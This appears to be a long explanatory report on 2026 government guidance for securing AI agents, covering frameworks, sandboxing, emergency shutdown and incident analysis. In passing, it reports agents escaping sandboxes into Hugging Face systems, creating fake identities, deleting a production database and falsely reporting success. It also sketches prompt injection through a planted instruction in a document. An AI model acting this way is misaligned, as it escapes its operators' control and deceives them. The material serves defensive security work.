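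GSA's final AI contract clause applies to agentic systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. GSA removed the draft's definitions of an LLM's developer, service provider, system integrator and system operator, so other buyers can't copy a division of duties among those roles from the clause. The prime contractor, which signs the contract with the government, remains responsible for implementing the clause, Wiley reports. GSA also capped the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25 per cent of the affected order, but that cap doesn't settle who would bear the loss if an agent made a mistaken payment.

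Even if the 90-day rule survived, it would cover only part of what an investigator needs. A requirement to preserve logs after an incident doesn't help if the agent never recorded the relevant action, or if the company deleted the record before anyone noticed a problem. An ordinary payment error may also not count as a security incident, in which case the requirement wouldn't apply.

The date when a retention period starts also matters. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI notified Australian officials on 10 September about something its agent had done in June. A company that kept records for only 90 days after the event could by then have deleted anything from before 12 June. A safer policy would keep routine logs for longer than it usually takes to discover a problem, then start a new preservation period when someone discovers an incident.

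## Using existing cybersecurity frameworks

Most of the controls described so far, from least privilege to incident response plans, are older than AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend that organisations handle AI security, including the security of agents, within established cybersecurity frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". A framework is an organised set of principles, controls or known threats that a company can check its systems against.

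### Agents as IT systems

The agencies argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" that run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and exchange data with other services, so they face many of the same threats as other IT systems. As organisations build AI into more of their work, it becomes harder to distinguish AI risks from other risks.

An attacker could find an agent's key in a configuration file and use it to edit a document that the agent consults, adding an instruction to send customer records to a stranger. If the agent complies, the stolen key and leaked records are familiar security problems, but the planted instruction is specific to LLMs. One team with access to all the evidence could connect these steps, whereas an AI team watching only the model would miss the theft of the key, and a security team ignoring the model wouldn't understand why a genuine agent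 had sent the records.

Many of the failures of 2025 and 2026 support the agencies' position. The PocketOS agent could delete the database because someone had left a token with full permissions where the agent could use it, and two-fifths of the MCP servers in the largest survey required no authentication. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes most of the identity problems with agents as ones that security staff have fought for decades. People lend agents their own passwords, and developers leave keys in plain text in configuration files and logs.

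If agents are IT systems, they need cybersecurity, but it doesn't follow that cybersecurity is all they need. A hospital has to protect a drug pump's software from hackers, but it also needs someone with medical training to check the doses. Similarly, a company could protect its uptime agent from every attacker, and the agent could still skip the security updates.

The agencies write that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and they ask organisations to strengthen AI-specific practices alongside established ones. Their recommendation to use existing frameworks is mainly about who should manage the risk and what procedures they should follow. This is easier to defend than a claim that existing controls are enough, which the agencies don't make.

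### The prerequisites in Appendix A

Appendix A presents the argument as a checklist of 18 prerequisites. Ten concern the design of a system, such as building it in a sandbox with rate limits. Eight concern development, including secure coding practices, supplier checks and threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how).

A company can work through most of the list before it has chosen an agent. If it finds its systems can issue only permanent keys, it knows what to fix first. NIST likewise recommends a "clear-eyed evaluation" of current identity practices, because agents will make any gaps worse.

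Only one of the 18 items is plainly new. In it, the agencies ask designers to make systems transparent enough to reveal "deception indicators", a term they don't define. A reasonable example would be an agent reporting that it finished a job when the system's log shows the job failed.

Another item tells organisations to use only components that the owner "fully understands". This cannot be followed literally, because nobody fully understands how an LLM produces its output, and the agencies themselves describe agents' decision-making as opaque. A workable version would require the owner to know what each component can read and change, who supplies it, and what happens if it fails.

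The appendix's item on threat modelling names three general resources: the OWASP Top 10 list of web application risks, the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the MITRE D3FEND catalogue of defences. The resources written for AI appear elsewhere in the guidance. A company that relied on the appendix alone might examine the agent's web server thoroughly but overlook risks specific to AI, such as instructions hidden in an email.

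### What each framework contributes

Secure by Design is the principle that suppliers should build security into a product from the start instead of leaving customers to add it. An agent designed this way might arrive with read-only access and logging switched on, and the customer would have to deliberately change either setting.

NIST's zero trust architecture separates the policy decision point from the point in the network that enforces its decisions. An agent fits into this design fairly easily as another source of requests.

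NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers kinds of harm that most security frameworks leave out, including harm that involves no attacker. It groups risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. For a procurement agent, a company might name someone to own the risk, list the people a wrong payment could hurt, measure how often the agent makes mistakes, and then decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it. The framework is voluntary and leaves the choice of technical controls to the company. The agencies include it only in their reading list, which understates the value of its broader coverage.

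MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS sorts them by the attacker's goal at each stage, as ATT&CK does for conventional attacks. A security team can go through the techniques one at a time and check whether each would show up in its logs.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes short lists of leading risks. Its 2025 list for LLM applications includes prompt injection and "excessive agency", which means giving software more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. A newer list for agentic applications includes insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another.

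The table matches some of the risks in the guidance to these and other frameworks that the agencies name.

| Agent risk | Familiar control | Framework | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much access | Least privilege, checked at every request | NIST zero trust architecture | Harmful use of access the agent needs |
| Stolen keys | Temporary credentials with a narrow scope | OAuth 2 | A genuine agent that an attacker has misled |
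| Planted instructions | Input checks and limits on tools | OWASP list for LLM applications | New wording that looks like ordinary business text |
| Malicious tools | Checks on where software came from and whether anyone has altered it | NIST Secure Software Development Framework; SLSA, a supply-chain standard | A remote tool that changes after approval |
| Unsafe settings | Safe defaults | Secure by Design | Access that the customer adds later |
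| Known attack techniques | Monitoring for signs of each technique | MITRE ATLAS | Damage that no attacker caused |
| Failures that spread between agents | Segmentation and checks on messages | OWASP list for agentic applications | False statements in valid messages from a trusted agent |
| Specification gaming | Risk assessment and testing | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Shortcuts that no tester thought of |

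The controls are weakest where the agent is genuine, its request is allowed and the result is still wrong.

### Limits that the agencies admit

The agencies concede that governance "designed for human actors" doesn't always work for agents, but they give no examples. One is probably the access review, in which many companies check every three months which employees still need which permissions. An agent may create a sub-agent that exists for only ten minutes, and a review at a random moment in a 90-day period would have about a one in 13,000 chance of catching it. The company would instead have to review the rule that creates sub-agents and gives them permissions.

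Separation of duties has a similar problem, because two copies of one model are much more likely than two employees to approve the same mistaken payment.

The agencies also describe the relevant standards as immature. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, similarly wrote in its comments to NIST that agents and their users expect detailed results from an identity infrastructure that "is still maturing in its use and deployment".

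NIST considers the problem harder for consumers than for companies. A company can give its own agents separate identities, but an online shop has little control over a customer's agent. If the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent is placing the order. Standards bodies are working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

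Threat lists may also be incomplete. According to the agencies, OWASP's list for LLMs and MITRE ATLAS focus on weaknesses in LLMs, while industry reports focus on the misuse of AI platforms, so both may miss attacks unique to agents. This criticism was already a little dated in May, because the agencies' own reading list includes OWASP's newer list for agentic applications. On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning that focuses on agentic systems and has a separate index of attacks on them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

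A longer list of attacks won't cover an agent that causes harm by itself. Two of the guidance's six authoring agencies, NSA and CISA, addressed this problem with NIST in October, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the limits set by its operator. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network, but the categories are "not coextensive". For example, an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may not have attacked any computer.

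The October document builds on NIST's existing frameworks, which is consistent with the advice to integrate, but it shows that integration can require new categories as well as new entries in old ones. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists updating the institute's general guide to incident response among future tasks.

### Separate standards or a separate discipline

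Agent-specific standards could settle questions that general frameworks leave open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and what would count as strong authentication for an agent. If five suppliers answer these questions differently, a company that uses all five may need up to ten separate arrangements to make their systems work together, one for each pair. Buyers would also struggle to compare the products.

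A separate discipline is harder to justify. A company would probably end up with two inventories, two approval processes and two emergency teams, and neither team might fully handle an attack like the one with the stolen key. The AI team, for example, might spot a misbehaving agent but lack the authority to disable its account. A company might also put off basic precautions it could take today, such as removing exposed keys, until specialists agreed on the new rules.

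A company can have agent-specific standards without a separate discipline by using NIST's overlays. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to one type of system. The catalogue's control on least privilege applies to any account, and an overlay for agents could add that every permission must expire when the task ends. The security team would keep the catalogue it already uses and learn only the additions.

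The remaining disagreement is about expertise. A security team can be responsible for the risk from agents without having anyone who knows how to test for specification gaming. The agencies recommend improving AI literacy across the organisation, but that may not be enough for one that builds or trains its own agents. It would need specialists, who could work within the security team or alongside it under the same procedures.

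### Where NIST's work on agents stands

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative's web page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), lists three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' identity and security. The page also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so the aims are commercial as well as technical. The initiative began with consultations, including a request for information on agent security that closed on 9 March.

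NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems on 20 October, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. It did so because an executive order of 29 September required US departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new name doesn't mean the overlays now cover only more powerful systems.

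NIST has proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. It has not published a draft of either. The only draft on the project's page is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies instead of acting. NIST originally hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, so the work is about a year behind.

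The planned overlays will also focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. This focus suits cases of stolen records or altered files, but it is less clear how well it would suit an agent that overspends through accurate, properly recorded purchases.

The work on identity has attracted more interest but is also at an early stage. The February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre has released a summary of the comments and opened an online collection of resources, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still refers to a "potential" project. The centre hasn't drafted a project description or decided whether to build a demonstration. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, continued the series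 of blog posts that *Back to the Future* began.

In the meantime, NIST recommends building on existing protocols. One of them, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes a program prove that it holds a private key as well as a token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would pass information about the original permission along a chain of people and agents, so that each delegation can reduce the authority instead of accidentally expanding it.

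NIST has not finished an overlay for agents, so a company choosing an agent now can't ask for compliance with one. The advice to use existing frameworks is therefore partly born of necessity.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method, for problems that arise between components. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so analysts examine who or what gives commands, what information those commands depend on, and when a command could cause harm.

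The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter and which conditions (hazards) could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what information comes back.
3. Identify the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, and add constraints to prevent it.

Suppose a water utility lets an agent control the pump that fills a town's storage tank. The tank can hold 1,000 cubic metres and now holds 400. The town uses 100 cubic metres an hour, and the pump delivers 300. The utility wants to keep at least 200 in reserve for fires. It tells the agent to keep the tank supplied at the lowest electricity cost.

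The losses to avoid are a town without enough water, a flood and a broken pump. In the control structure, an operator sets the agent's goal and can override it. The agent sends "start" and "stop" commands to a controller, a small industrial computer that runs the pump. A sensor reports the water level to the agent and the operator.

STPA recognises four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller or agent may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let an action last too long or stop too soon.

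| Type of unsafe action | Example | Result | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The agent never starts the pump | The tank falls below its reserve after two hours | The controller starts the pump at 250 cubic metres without waiting for the agent |
| A command is harmful | The agent starts the pump while the valve beyond it is closed | The pump overheats | The controller refuses to start the pump until the valve is open |
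| The timing or order is wrong | The agent waits three hours for cheaper electricity | The tank falls to 100 cubic metres, half the reserve | The same automatic start at 250 cubic metres |
| The duration is wrong | The agent runs the pump for four hours | The tank is full after three hours and spills 200 cubic metres in the fourth | A separate float switch cuts the pump's power at 950 cubic metres |

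The delay for cheaper electricity is the most revealing case because a team that tested each component separately would find nothing wrong. The sensor is accurate, the pump works, and the agent has only the permissions it needs. No attacker is involved, and the delay serves the goal of reducing costs.

Stopping too soon can be just as dangerous. If the utility plans a six-hour power cut, the tank needs 800 cubic metres beforehand to stay above its reserve. An agent that stops filling at 500 leaves the town without water an hour before the power returns. The automatic start won't work during the cut because the pump has no electricity. The utility would need a different constraint, such as requiring an operator to approve the filling plan before any planned power cut.

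In the last step, the analysts look for causes. The agent might run the pump for four hours because the sensor is stuck at 400 cubic metres. Continuing to pump is sensible given that reading, and a second agent relying on the same sensor would probably agree. The float switch prevents the overflow because it responds to the water without depending on the sensor or a model.

STPA for Security (STPA-Sec) extends the method to deliberate attacks. Analysts keep the same list of unsafe actions and consider how an attacker could cause them. To make the tank overflow, an attacker could falsify the sensor's readings, plant an instruction in a maintenance note or steal the agent's key. Each route needs its own defence, but the float switch would limit the damage from all three, as long as nobody can disable it remotely.

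The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, so under their guidance the utility shouldn't give an agent this job at present. The method is still useful for showing why a task that sounds routine isn't low-risk.

STPA takes more work as agents gain more tools. The pump agent has two commands, so the analysts have eight combinations to consider. For an agent with 50 tools, they have 200, even before they account for conditions such as a closed valve or a power cut. An agent with access to a command line can write commands that nobody has listed. The analysts can group commands by their effects, such as "change a setting", but they may overlook a dangerous detail. Restricting the agent's tools first makes the analysis easier and the system safer.

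The method also doesn't estimate how likely each unsafe action is, so a company needs other evidence to decide which constraints to implement first. The agencies call system-theoretic approaches "essential" for agents, but they cite no study in which STPA revealed problems in an LLM agent that other methods had missed. Their recommendation rests on the method's good fit with the problem.

### Investigating an incident with CAST

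The agencies recommend investigating incidents with CAST, which applies the same ideas. Investigators establish what happened and draw the control structure as it was at the time. For each person, organisation and piece of software, they then ask what it was supposed to control, what information it had, and why its action made sense given that information. Finally, they look for weaknesses in the connections between the parts.

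The PocketOS case would suit this method. Investigators would ask why such a powerful token was on the user's machine, and why the hosting company, Railway, had delayed deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through its API.

One plausible explanation is that the designers expected the interface to be used by programs tested in advance, and the dashboard by people, who make mistakes. An agent uses the same interface but chooses its commands as it goes along. If the investigators confirmed this, Railway would need to check its other interfaces for the same assumption, as would any company that lets agents use interfaces built for conventional software.

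## Other official publications on AI security

Besides general security frameworks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies could draw on joint advice about AI that they and their allies had been publishing since 2023, mainly on protecting AI systems from attackers. The May 2026 guidance keeps much of that advice and adds the danger that an AI system does harm with access its owner has given it. Some of the agencies have since gone further, mainly on how to contain an agent and how to shut one down.

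### Four earlier documents

The guidance links to four earlier allied publications on AI.

| Publication | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | November 2023 | NCSC-UK and CISA led; agencies from 18 countries signed, including the other Five Eyes members, France, Germany, Japan and Singapore | Building and running machine-learning systems of any kind |
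| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | 15 April 2024 | NSA led; CISA, the FBI and the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and UK centres joined | Running an AI system that another organisation built |
| *AI Data Security* | 22 May 2025 | NSA led; CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and UK centres joined | Protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use |
| *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | December 2025 | CISA and the Australian centre led; NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK, Germany and the Netherlands joined | AI in systems that run physical equipment |

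The 2023 guidelines are the closest model for the 2026 guidance. Both arrange their recommendations by the same stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The 2023 guidelines also advise developers to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, such as changing files. This was a minor item at the time, when most AI systems produced only text or predictions for people to use, but the agencies made it one of their main concerns in 2026.

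*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is largely about preventing theft and sabotage. It recommends strict protection for a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output, because anyone who copies them has the model. The 2026 guidance keeps the earlier advice on access control and logging but doesn't discuss weights. Many companies use their agents' models over the internet and never hold the weights, but they do hold the credentials that let the agents act. While the 2024 paper is mainly about protecting the AI system, the 2026 guidance also covers restricting what the system can do with its own accounts.

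*AI Data Security* covers data that a company gets from others, data that an attacker has altered ("poisoned"), and drift, in which the world changes until the training data no longer describes it. It recommends remedies including digital signatures and fingerprints that reveal tampering. The 2026 guidance mentions poisoning only briefly and lists drift among the things to monitor. The agencies are more concerned with what an agent reads while it works, and the older remedies help less with that. A company can sign a training set once and check the signature before every use, but the signature on a supplier's email shows who sent it, not whether it contains a planted instruction.

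Operational technology (OT), such as the water utility's pump controller, is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The OT principles advise that LLMs should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such systems. The 2026 guidance refers operators to these principles for advice on governance, and it rules out most of the same uses by limiting agents to low-risk tasks. A utility would still need both documents, since the 2026 guidance does not cover valves, sensors or running a plant by hand when the AI fails.

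The 2026 guidance is the fifth document in the table. One law firm described it as the third in a series, which is right if the series consists of NSA's 2024 and 2025 sheets and the new guidance. But the agencies don't number their publications or present these three as a set, and Australia, not NSA, led the 2026 guidance. A series starting in 2024 would also leave out the earlier guidelines that supplied the four-stage layout. The signatories also vary. Canada did not sign the 2025 sheet, and the FBI signed all four earlier documents but not the 2026 guidance. The agencies give no reason for the FBI's absence.

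### May to July 2026

NCSC-UK published its blog post "Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI" on 15 May. It mostly summarises the joint guidance but is more specific about responsibility. According to the copy in New Business, an organisation should know, before connecting an agent to real systems or data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

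The British agency adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". The joint guidance doesn't cover incentives. They matter because a manager with full authority to stop the agents at the first odd payment may still wait for a second if the manager's bonus depends on how many invoices the agents process each month. In its post, the agency also asks for incident plans that cover "loss of control", a phrase the joint text doesn't use.

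Other agencies published on narrower subjects. The NSA followed with a sheet on the Model Context Protocol on 20 May, and ASD issued guidance on how an agent's harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a joint statement. Its subject was "frontier AI", the most advanced models, and their ability to find and exploit software flaws very quickly and on a large scale. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* lists four requests to the leaders of organisations:

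- Understand and assess risk, readiness and accountability.
- Put basic security practices and controls first.
- Give the people in charge of cybersecurity enough authority and resources.
- Stay involved as threats and advice change.

None of these is about how to set up an agent. A company that doesn't use AI has as much reason to follow them as one that runs a hundred agents, because either could be a target.

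The Five Eyes statement said that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes this sentence, but its headline makes the statement sound like a forecast of when attacks will begin. In New Zealand's announcement, the leaders described AI as already lowering barriers for attackers. Their point about assumptions also applies to the agencies' own advice, since NCSC-UK published stricter recommendations less than four months after the joint guidance came out.

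The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its web edition on 21 July and last modified it on 10 September. The original recommends adopting agentic AI "with security in mind", while the Canadian edition recommends adopting it "cautiously by carefully assessing its use". The Canadian wording is closer to the document's title, but both editions rule out broad or unrestricted access and limit agentic AI to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian table of contents doesn't list the chapter on future risks or Appendix A, so the original is the better starting point for a reader who wants the 18 prerequisites.

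### Sandboxes and emergency shutdown

NCSC-UK's interim advice of 20 August is a more substantial change. The agency wrote it mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes it in detail. Much of the advice repeats the joint guidance, including least privilege, a separate identity for each agent and human oversight of risky work. The table shows where the interim advice is firmer or covers something new.

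| Subject | Joint guidance, May | NCSC-UK's interim advice, August |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Test agents in a sandbox before release; limit their actions by sandboxing or other means "where required" | Always run agents in a sandbox |
| Network access | Consider human approval for outgoing traffic | Deny access by default where possible and allow only the connections the agent needs |
| Stopping an agent | Let people interrupt it; use software that can trigger alerts or pauses | Always be able to halt it immediately, including by cutting its network access and its link to the model |
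| Keys | Give agents temporary credentials with minimal access | Do the same, and consider a proxy that adds the key so that the agent never sees it |
| Long tasks | Compare the agent's goals with an approved version | Also repeat critical instructions that the agent might lose |
| Outsiders | No advice on helping them identify an agent | Make it easy for them to trace an agent's activity to its operator |

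The joint guidance lists building a system's infrastructure in a "secure, sandboxed environment" among the prerequisites in Appendix A. But elsewhere the agencies ask for isolation only "where possible", so an operator could reasonably conclude that a well-tested agent no longer needs a sandbox. The August advice rules out that conclusion. Infosecurity Magazine links robust sandboxes to higher-risk deployments. This is consistent with Turner's account if every agent needs a sandbox and riskier agents need stronger ones.

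For particularly risky work, NCSC-UK considers a disconnected environment the most robust choice, with all necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand. In the AI Security Institute's hacking challenge, such an environment would have lacked the connection that the agents used to contact real people.

NCSC-UK sets out four levels of network restriction for agents, from unrestricted access to no outside access. At the strictest level, the organisation hosts the model itself, so it cannot use models that developers offer only over the internet. A similar scale for computing hardware runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware. Unlike the joint guidance, these scales give a company a way to describe how isolated an agent is now and what the next improvement would be.

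NCSC-UK suggests using a proxy that holds unexpected connections until a person approves them when an agent must reach the internet and a list of permitted addresses gives too little control. As with any other approval system, this could produce a long queue if the agent visits many new sites, so it works best for an agent that should rarely need to.

A sandbox can also have flaws, and a capable agent may find them, as OpenAI's models did before they entered Hugging Face's systems. NCSC-UK therefore recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks on how each is configured. It warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent product, because an attacker may bypass them or they may be too weak for risky work.

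The advice on keys addresses a weakness that temporary credentials leave open. An agent normally holds its key, so planted instructions could make it send the key to a stranger. With a proxy, the agent sends its request without a key and the proxy adds one before passing it to the service, so the agent has no key to reveal. The agent can still misuse its access while connected, so the proxy also needs rules about which requests to pass on.

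NCSC-UK also considers how instructions can be lost during a long job. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may compress earlier text into a summary. If the operator wrote "do not contact anyone outside the company" at the start, the summary might keep the goal and drop the restriction. Repeating the restriction helps, but the agency warns operators not to "rely on prompting alone". A network rule that blocks outside addresses would still apply even if the summary omitted the restriction.

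NCSC-UK's advice on emergency shutdown is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug". The agency points out that this may take more than stopping the agent's process. Suppose an agent runs on a company's server, uses a model on a supplier's computers and has started two sub-agents on other machines. Killing the process on the server may leave both sub-agents running. Cutting the link to the model stops them from getting new decisions, but a script that one of them has already written can still run without the model. Removing network access stops the script from reaching other systems, although it could still delete files on its own machine.

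An agent that acts every two seconds will take 150 more actions in the five minutes it takes someone to find out who can disconnect it, so a company has to prepare and practise the shutdown in advance. The joint guidance asks for incident response plans that can contain a compromised agent, and a company could have included these preparations in such a plan. The August advice makes shutdown an explicit requirement and also applies when no attacker has compromised anything.

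An immediate halt is hard to combine with the joint guidance's advice on graceful degradation. Combining the two is easier if the agent works in small steps that each leave the machine in working order.

NCSC-UK suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This helps with problems that develop over minutes or hours, but people wouldn't have reacted quickly enough to save PocketOS's database.

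The suggestion on tracing is meant to help people outside the operator's organization. An operator could use internet addresses publicly registered in its name, or add identifying information to the agent's messages. If the agent probes a stranger's website, the website's owner can then contact the operator, who may not know anything is wrong. An agent that creates fake identities, as one did in the AI Security Institute's test, could leave the identifying information out of its messages. Hiding its network address would be harder if the sandbox forces all traffic through the operator's connection.

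The August advice carries only NCSC-UK's authority. As of early December 2026, neither the formal guidance meant to replace it nor a revised joint text appeared to have been published. Meanwhile, a British organisation that runs highly autonomous agents should use both documents and follow the August advice where it is stricter. Organisations in the other four countries have good reason to do the same, although their agencies haven't asked them to.

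On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They note that the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for model tests.

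The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Shutting down unwanted activity is part of the response, as in the British advice. The later stages go beyond both the joint guidance and the British advice as Turner describes it. Before restarting an agent, the organisation should verify and strengthen the agent's containment. The organisation should also coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. In the joint guidance, the agencies encourage organisations to share threat intelligence with partners but don't ask them to report incidents to the authorities. Only American agencies wrote the October document, so it isn't a revision of the joint text.

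### Using AI for defence

Careful adoption is about harm from an organisation's own agents. The June statement's call to action is about attackers who use AI against an organisation, a danger it faces whether or not it has any agents. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict between the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and the statement's description of AI as offering "powerful tools to strengthen defence".

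CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous incidents involving these frameworks at US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. An agentic offensive framework is software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster and on more targets, but the attackers' techniques and the flaws they exploit stay the same.

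NCSC-UK reached the same conclusion about recent incidents, finding that none of the exploited weaknesses was new (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). The attackers' tools were also common, and many ran on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. However, the attackers could now attack more quickly and persistently at low cost.

CISA's advice is conventional and applies even to organisations that don't use agents. It tells organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates promptly, use login methods that resist phishing and apply least privilege. Least privilege helps against both intruders and mistaken agents, since it limits what either can do with an account.

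Companies can also use AI cautiously for defence. For example, an agent can search a sandboxed copy of a company's code for flaws and report them to an engineer, without changing anything itself. This still carries some risk, because the agent reads confidential code. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, NCSC-UK warned in May of information leaks, weak sandboxing, excessive permissions and access to live systems. The joint guidance raises largely the same concerns about agentic AI in general.

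NCSC-UK also doubts that most organisations should prioritise finding more flaws, and considers it more important to fix known ones and control access. According to its figures, the main public catalogue added more than 40,000 software flaws in 2025. CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited grew by about 400, or roughly one for every hundred catalogued, and around 40 of those were being exploited before a fix existed. If an agent finds 1,000 flaws in a company's software and the engineers can fix 50 a month, they have 20 months of work and need to know which few flaws matter most.

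The joint guidance requires prior human approval for high-impact actions, which conflicts with letting defensive agents act on live systems without waiting for a person. Changing a live system to block an attack is rarely low-risk. In July, NCSC-UK set out a plan for such agents, called the Cyber Shield. According to Computer Weekly, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, without necessarily needing human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* adds that agents would find and mitigate flaws "beyond human scale".

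A hospital's security agent might detect at 3 a.m. that a server is sending a large amount of data to an unfamiliar address. If the data is being stolen at 100 megabits per second, 22.5 gigabytes will leave if a person takes half an hour to respond. If the server is sending scans to an outside specialist, disconnecting it could delay an urgent diagnosis. The agent may not be able to distinguish the two cases, and waiting for approval is safer only in the second.

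The guidance's method of classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility offers a partial answer to this trade-off, although the guidance doesn't discuss it. The hospital could let the agent block a single connection from an office computer for 30 minutes while it calls someone, because the block is narrow and easy to lift, so a mistake would do little harm. It could still require a person's approval for anything that affects clinical systems, and keep enough staff on call to answer quickly.

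The Cyber Shield is also a plan for a future capability. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it requires AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use with confidence on live systems, and agents that stay under the control of individual organisations. The joint guidance describes agents as opaque and the methods for testing them as immature. If both descriptions are right, the technology doesn't yet meet the plan's conditions. The two policies would then contradict each other only if NCSC-UK went ahead before it met them.

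In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, partly because mistakes harm defenders more. An attacker whose agent fails against 95 of 100 companies still gets into five, and doesn't care if it crashes a few servers. A defender whose agent wrongly disconnects five of 100 servers has caused an outage. This is a good argument for adopting AI carefully in defence too, even though attackers are not being careful.

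### Agent policies outside the alliance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. China issued a policy on AI agents on 8 May, a week after the joint guidance.

Like the joint guidance, Singapore's framework asks organisations to assess risks before deployment, limit an agent's autonomy and access, set checkpoints for human approval, and use technical controls throughout the agent's life. But it lets organisations choose suitable uses and set limits to match, while the joint guidance confines all agents to low-risk tasks for now. Singapore's framework also sets out separate responsibilities for the people who use agents, and asks organisations to inform and train them. The joint guidance addresses developers, vendors and operators, and recommends better AI literacy, but it offers little advice to employees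 who give agents instructions.

ETSI EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. NCSC-UK's May post describes the standard as covering agents, though it isn't specifically about them, and the joint guidance includes it in its reading list. The standard grew out of a code of practice that the UK government published in 2025, so it isn't wholly independent of the Five Eyes alliance.

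The ETSI standard separates what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do, so a buyer can put the standard in a contract and an assessor can check a product against it. The joint guidance does not make this distinction in its 108 recommendations. However, the standard is less useful than the guidance on problems specific to agents, such as delegation between them or a permission checked only at start-up.

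The ETSI standard also covers the end of a system's life, which the four stages of the joint guidance leave out. When a company retires an agent, its memory may still hold customers' details and its keys may still work. Removing the agent's entry from the trusted registry described in the guidance would deal with the keys, but the guidance doesn't tell the company what to do with the memory. The company could fill this gap by following the standard's disposal requirements.

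## The advice to adopt slowly and how it was received

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set a stricter limit than Singapore's framework. They write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

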